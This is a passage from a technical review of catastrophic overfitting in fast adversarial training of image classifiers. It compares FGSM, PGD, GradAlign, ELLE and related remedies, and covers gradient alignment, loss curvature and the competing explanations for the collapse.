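The predicted label stays correct along the whole step with the straight loss, but with the bent loss it is wrong from about t = 0.5 to t = 7.5. FGSM steps over this interval and lands where the loss is back at 0.30. It computes the slope only at the image, where it is 0.80, and a constant slope of 0.80 would raise the loss by 6.4 over the full step. PGD with steps of 2 recomputes the slope after each step and stops at the peak.

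FGSM training evaluates the loss only at t = 8, so it favours the bent loss (0.30) over the straight one (0.62), even though the bent loss has a worst value three times as high. Once the loss has bent like this, the FGSM examples are no harder than unmodified images, and training on them leaves the network about as vulnerable as a naturally trained one. Downward curvature therefore disables the attack used in training, whereas upward curvature in the earlier bounds helped the attacker.

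Two observations on real networks match the sketch. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, so the bad stretch lay closer to the image than in the sketch. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" training examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few were present before the collapse.

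### Gradient alignment

To measure how straight the loss is around an image, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point nearby. Gradient alignment is the average of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

over images x and random changes η, where each component of η is uniform between −ε and ε. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the limit and about 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

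In the run described above, alignment fell from a cosine of 0.95 to 0.05 (angles of about 18° and 87°) within one epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell at the same time. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell in the same way. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so one step raised the loss almost as much as many steps did. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* found that the error of the linear approximation also jumped at the moment of collapse.

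Gradient alignment uses only directions, so multiplying the loss by a constant leaves it unchanged, which is an advantage over raw curvature. It also ignores any bending that changes the gradient's length but not its direction. In the linear two-class model, the loss is curved but alignment is exactly 1. Teymourian and colleagues derive the link to the Hessian for a related measure, the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the training attack. For a short step α along v,

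1 − cos ≈ ½α²‖(Hv)⊥‖²/‖∇ℓ‖²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the change in gradient direction to a single filter in a small network, which had one layer of four filters and was trained at 10/255. After the collapse, this filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise. Its output was negative on most patches of an unmodified image, so the ReLU was off. Faint random noise switched nearly half of these units on, and the gradient then came from different parts of the image. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that were responsible.

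### Shorter steps

If FGSM fails because the loss bends over the length of its step, a shorter step should help. Wong and colleagues had recommended starting FGSM from a random point, and thought this worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start also shortens the perturbation. With the recommended settings and a limit of 8/255, the perturbation is on average as long as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255.

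They then trained with a step of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step of 8/255. They also ran PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner of the permitted box, where FGSM examples lie. The resulting model was as robust as one from ordinary PGD training (50.6% and 50.5%), so a lack of variety alone cannot explain the failure.

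A shorter step only postpones the failure. Without early stopping, random-start training worked up to a perturbation limit of 9/255 but lost all robustness at 10/255.

### GradAlign and other penalties

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of 1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)) to the FGSM training loss. Unlike the CURE penalty described earlier, this term cannot be lowered just by shrinking the gradients. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained without early stopping, averaged over five runs. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, with the same perturbation limit as in training.

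| Training | Unmodified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Unmodified, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + gradient penalty | 77.5% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 13.6% |
| FGSM + CURE | 80.2% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 25.4% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
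| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful with only 1,000 test images attacked. At 16/255, the slope penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between runs, while CURE and GradAlign, which act on changes in the gradient, gave consistent results. Even two-step PGD training broke down in some runs at this size.

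GradAlign does not match ten-step PGD training. On photographs of house numbers at 12/255, its robust accuracy was 24.0%, compared with 38.3% for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so the penalty was not needed to prevent collapse at those sizes.

### A cheaper measure of straightness

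GradAlign made FGSM training about three times as slow because, like CURE, it requires differentiating twice. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a penalty called ELLE to avoid the second differentiation. Linearity can be checked from loss values alone, because a linear loss halfway between two points equals the average of its values at the ends. For the bent loss in the sketch, the ends average 0.30 and the midpoint is 1.90, a gap of 1.60 that a penalty can reduce with ordinary backpropagation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that adapting the penalty's strength during training helps greatly, especially at large perturbation sizes.

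In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods under one protocol. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255 over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% (0.3) | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% (25.3) | 2,943 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% (0.6) | 5,612 s |
| PGD | 44.3% (0.1) | 6,954 s |
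| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% (0.2) | 7,027 s |

Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so plain FGSM training does not show 0% here. ELLE took about half the time of GradAlign but was unreliable: its mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same calculation suggests that the failed run scored about 37% under 50-step PGD, so PGD badly overstated its robustness, and selecting checkpoints by PGD accuracy could not rule it out. GradAlign was reliable but took only a fifth less time than PGD training.

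### Causing the failure on purpose

Penalties that keep the loss straight prevent the collapse, but they don't explain why the loss bends. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the images. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image that depended only on the image's class and changed each pixel value by β. Then they trained networks with FGSM at limits of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images is stable.

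When β was far below the attack limit ε, the networks ignored the patterns and were as robust as before. When it was far above ε, the pattern was enough to classify the image even under attack, and robustness was high. But when β was close to ε, training failed and robust accuracy fell to zero. In that range the pattern perfectly predicts the label of an unattacked image, but an attacker can erase most of it.

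To see what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on the original images and on images carrying another class's pattern. With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, the naturally trained network relied only on the patterns, while the PGD-trained network also used the original content. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed at about epoch 8, and after that it relied on the patterns. The researchers call the collapse a "learning shortcut" because a network that has made FGSM ineffective no longer needs the features that are harder to learn.

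They also tracked curvature, measured as the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply in both FGSM and PGD training before epoch 8. Under PGD it then levelled off, but under FGSM it rose sharply again and ended 100 times as high. Training on the original images at 8/255 gave the same two phases. Because curvature also rises in PGD training, a rise alone is not enough to cause the collapse. Unlike FGSM, PGD can still find the high loss once the surface has begun to bend, so training pushes that loss back down.

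In a control experiment, they first removed from each image whatever overlapped with the patterns. Curvature then stayed low, and none of the combinations of β and ε they had used before caused a collapse. They conclude that the loss bends because the network has to combine the two kinds of feature. The result fits this view, but removing the overlap also makes the task much easier, because a linear classifier can now use the patterns robustly. The experiment shows that the images influence both curvature and collapse, but it does not isolate the effect of curvature on collapse. The top eigenvalue is also an indirect sign of the problem, because it measures the strongest upward bending of the loss at the image, whereas FGSM fails when the loss turns down farther from the image.

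Removing fine detail from the original images gave further evidence that the data matter. At 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same smoothed images. At 16/255, FGSM training still ended at 0.0%.

### Does the bending come first?

Measurements taken once per epoch cannot show whether the loss surface becomes more curved before robustness disappears. Teymourian and colleagues measured every few batches and found that gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient alignment did.

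*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a longer warning. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness was lost. But Pan smoothed these curves, which can make a decline look longer than it was. In his unsmoothed comparison of checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint that was still robust. The order of events is the same in both studies, but the length of the warning is uncertain.

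Teymourian and colleagues use the early bending to choose the size of the training step. They divide the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of a step by the slope at its start, and call the ratio v. If the loss is quadratic along that line, it peaks at α₀/(1 − v), where α₀ is the length of the step. In the sketch, the slope falls from 0.80 to 0.40 over a step of 2, so v is 0.5 and the formula gives 4, which matches the peak. Their method sets a maximum step size from a running average of v, then draws a random size below it for each pixel value. They attribute much of the method's success to the variety of step sizes. But drawing sizes below a maximum also makes the steps shorter on average, and the experiments with a step of 7/255 showed that shorter steps alone can help.

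### Drifting weights and forgotten features

Pan offers a rival explanation based on the weights. During FGSM training he kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights removed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. He concludes that the weights drift along directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, so training does not correct the drift.

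Pan's training protocol uses smoothed labels, which may partly explain the flatness. With a smoothing factor of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, and a uniform guess scores 2.30, so a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the useful range. Pan also found that the drift in plain FGSM training is biased and eventually shifts the average too, which suggests that the drift has a consistent direction rather than being random.

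His remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 percentage points. This prevented the collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs, with an accuracy of 50.5% under AutoAttack, but it did not work with plain FGSM training. The method it worked with also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, so the result does not show that the shape of the loss is irrelevant. The two explanations are compatible, because if the loss rises and then falls before the FGSM point, the training objective would not reflect a drop in robustness.

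*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. This agrees with the pattern experiments, but the forgetting could be either a cause or a result of the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) prevents the failure by adapting the norm that limits the attack, using only 1.02 times the computation of FGSM training. With a noisy start and a consistency term, its method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so an explicit curvature penalty is not the only effective remedy.

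Local non-linearity has the most support as the immediate cause of the collapse. It appears before robustness is lost, and penalising it prevents the failure even at 16/255. The feature explanation has the best evidence for why the loss becomes non-linear, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could produce the collapse at will, though mostly with artificial patterns. However, the non-linearity has to be of a particular kind. According to *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021), high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. The sketch suggests that this is because a loss that curves steadily upwards is non-linear but still highest at the FGSM point, where training can reduce it.
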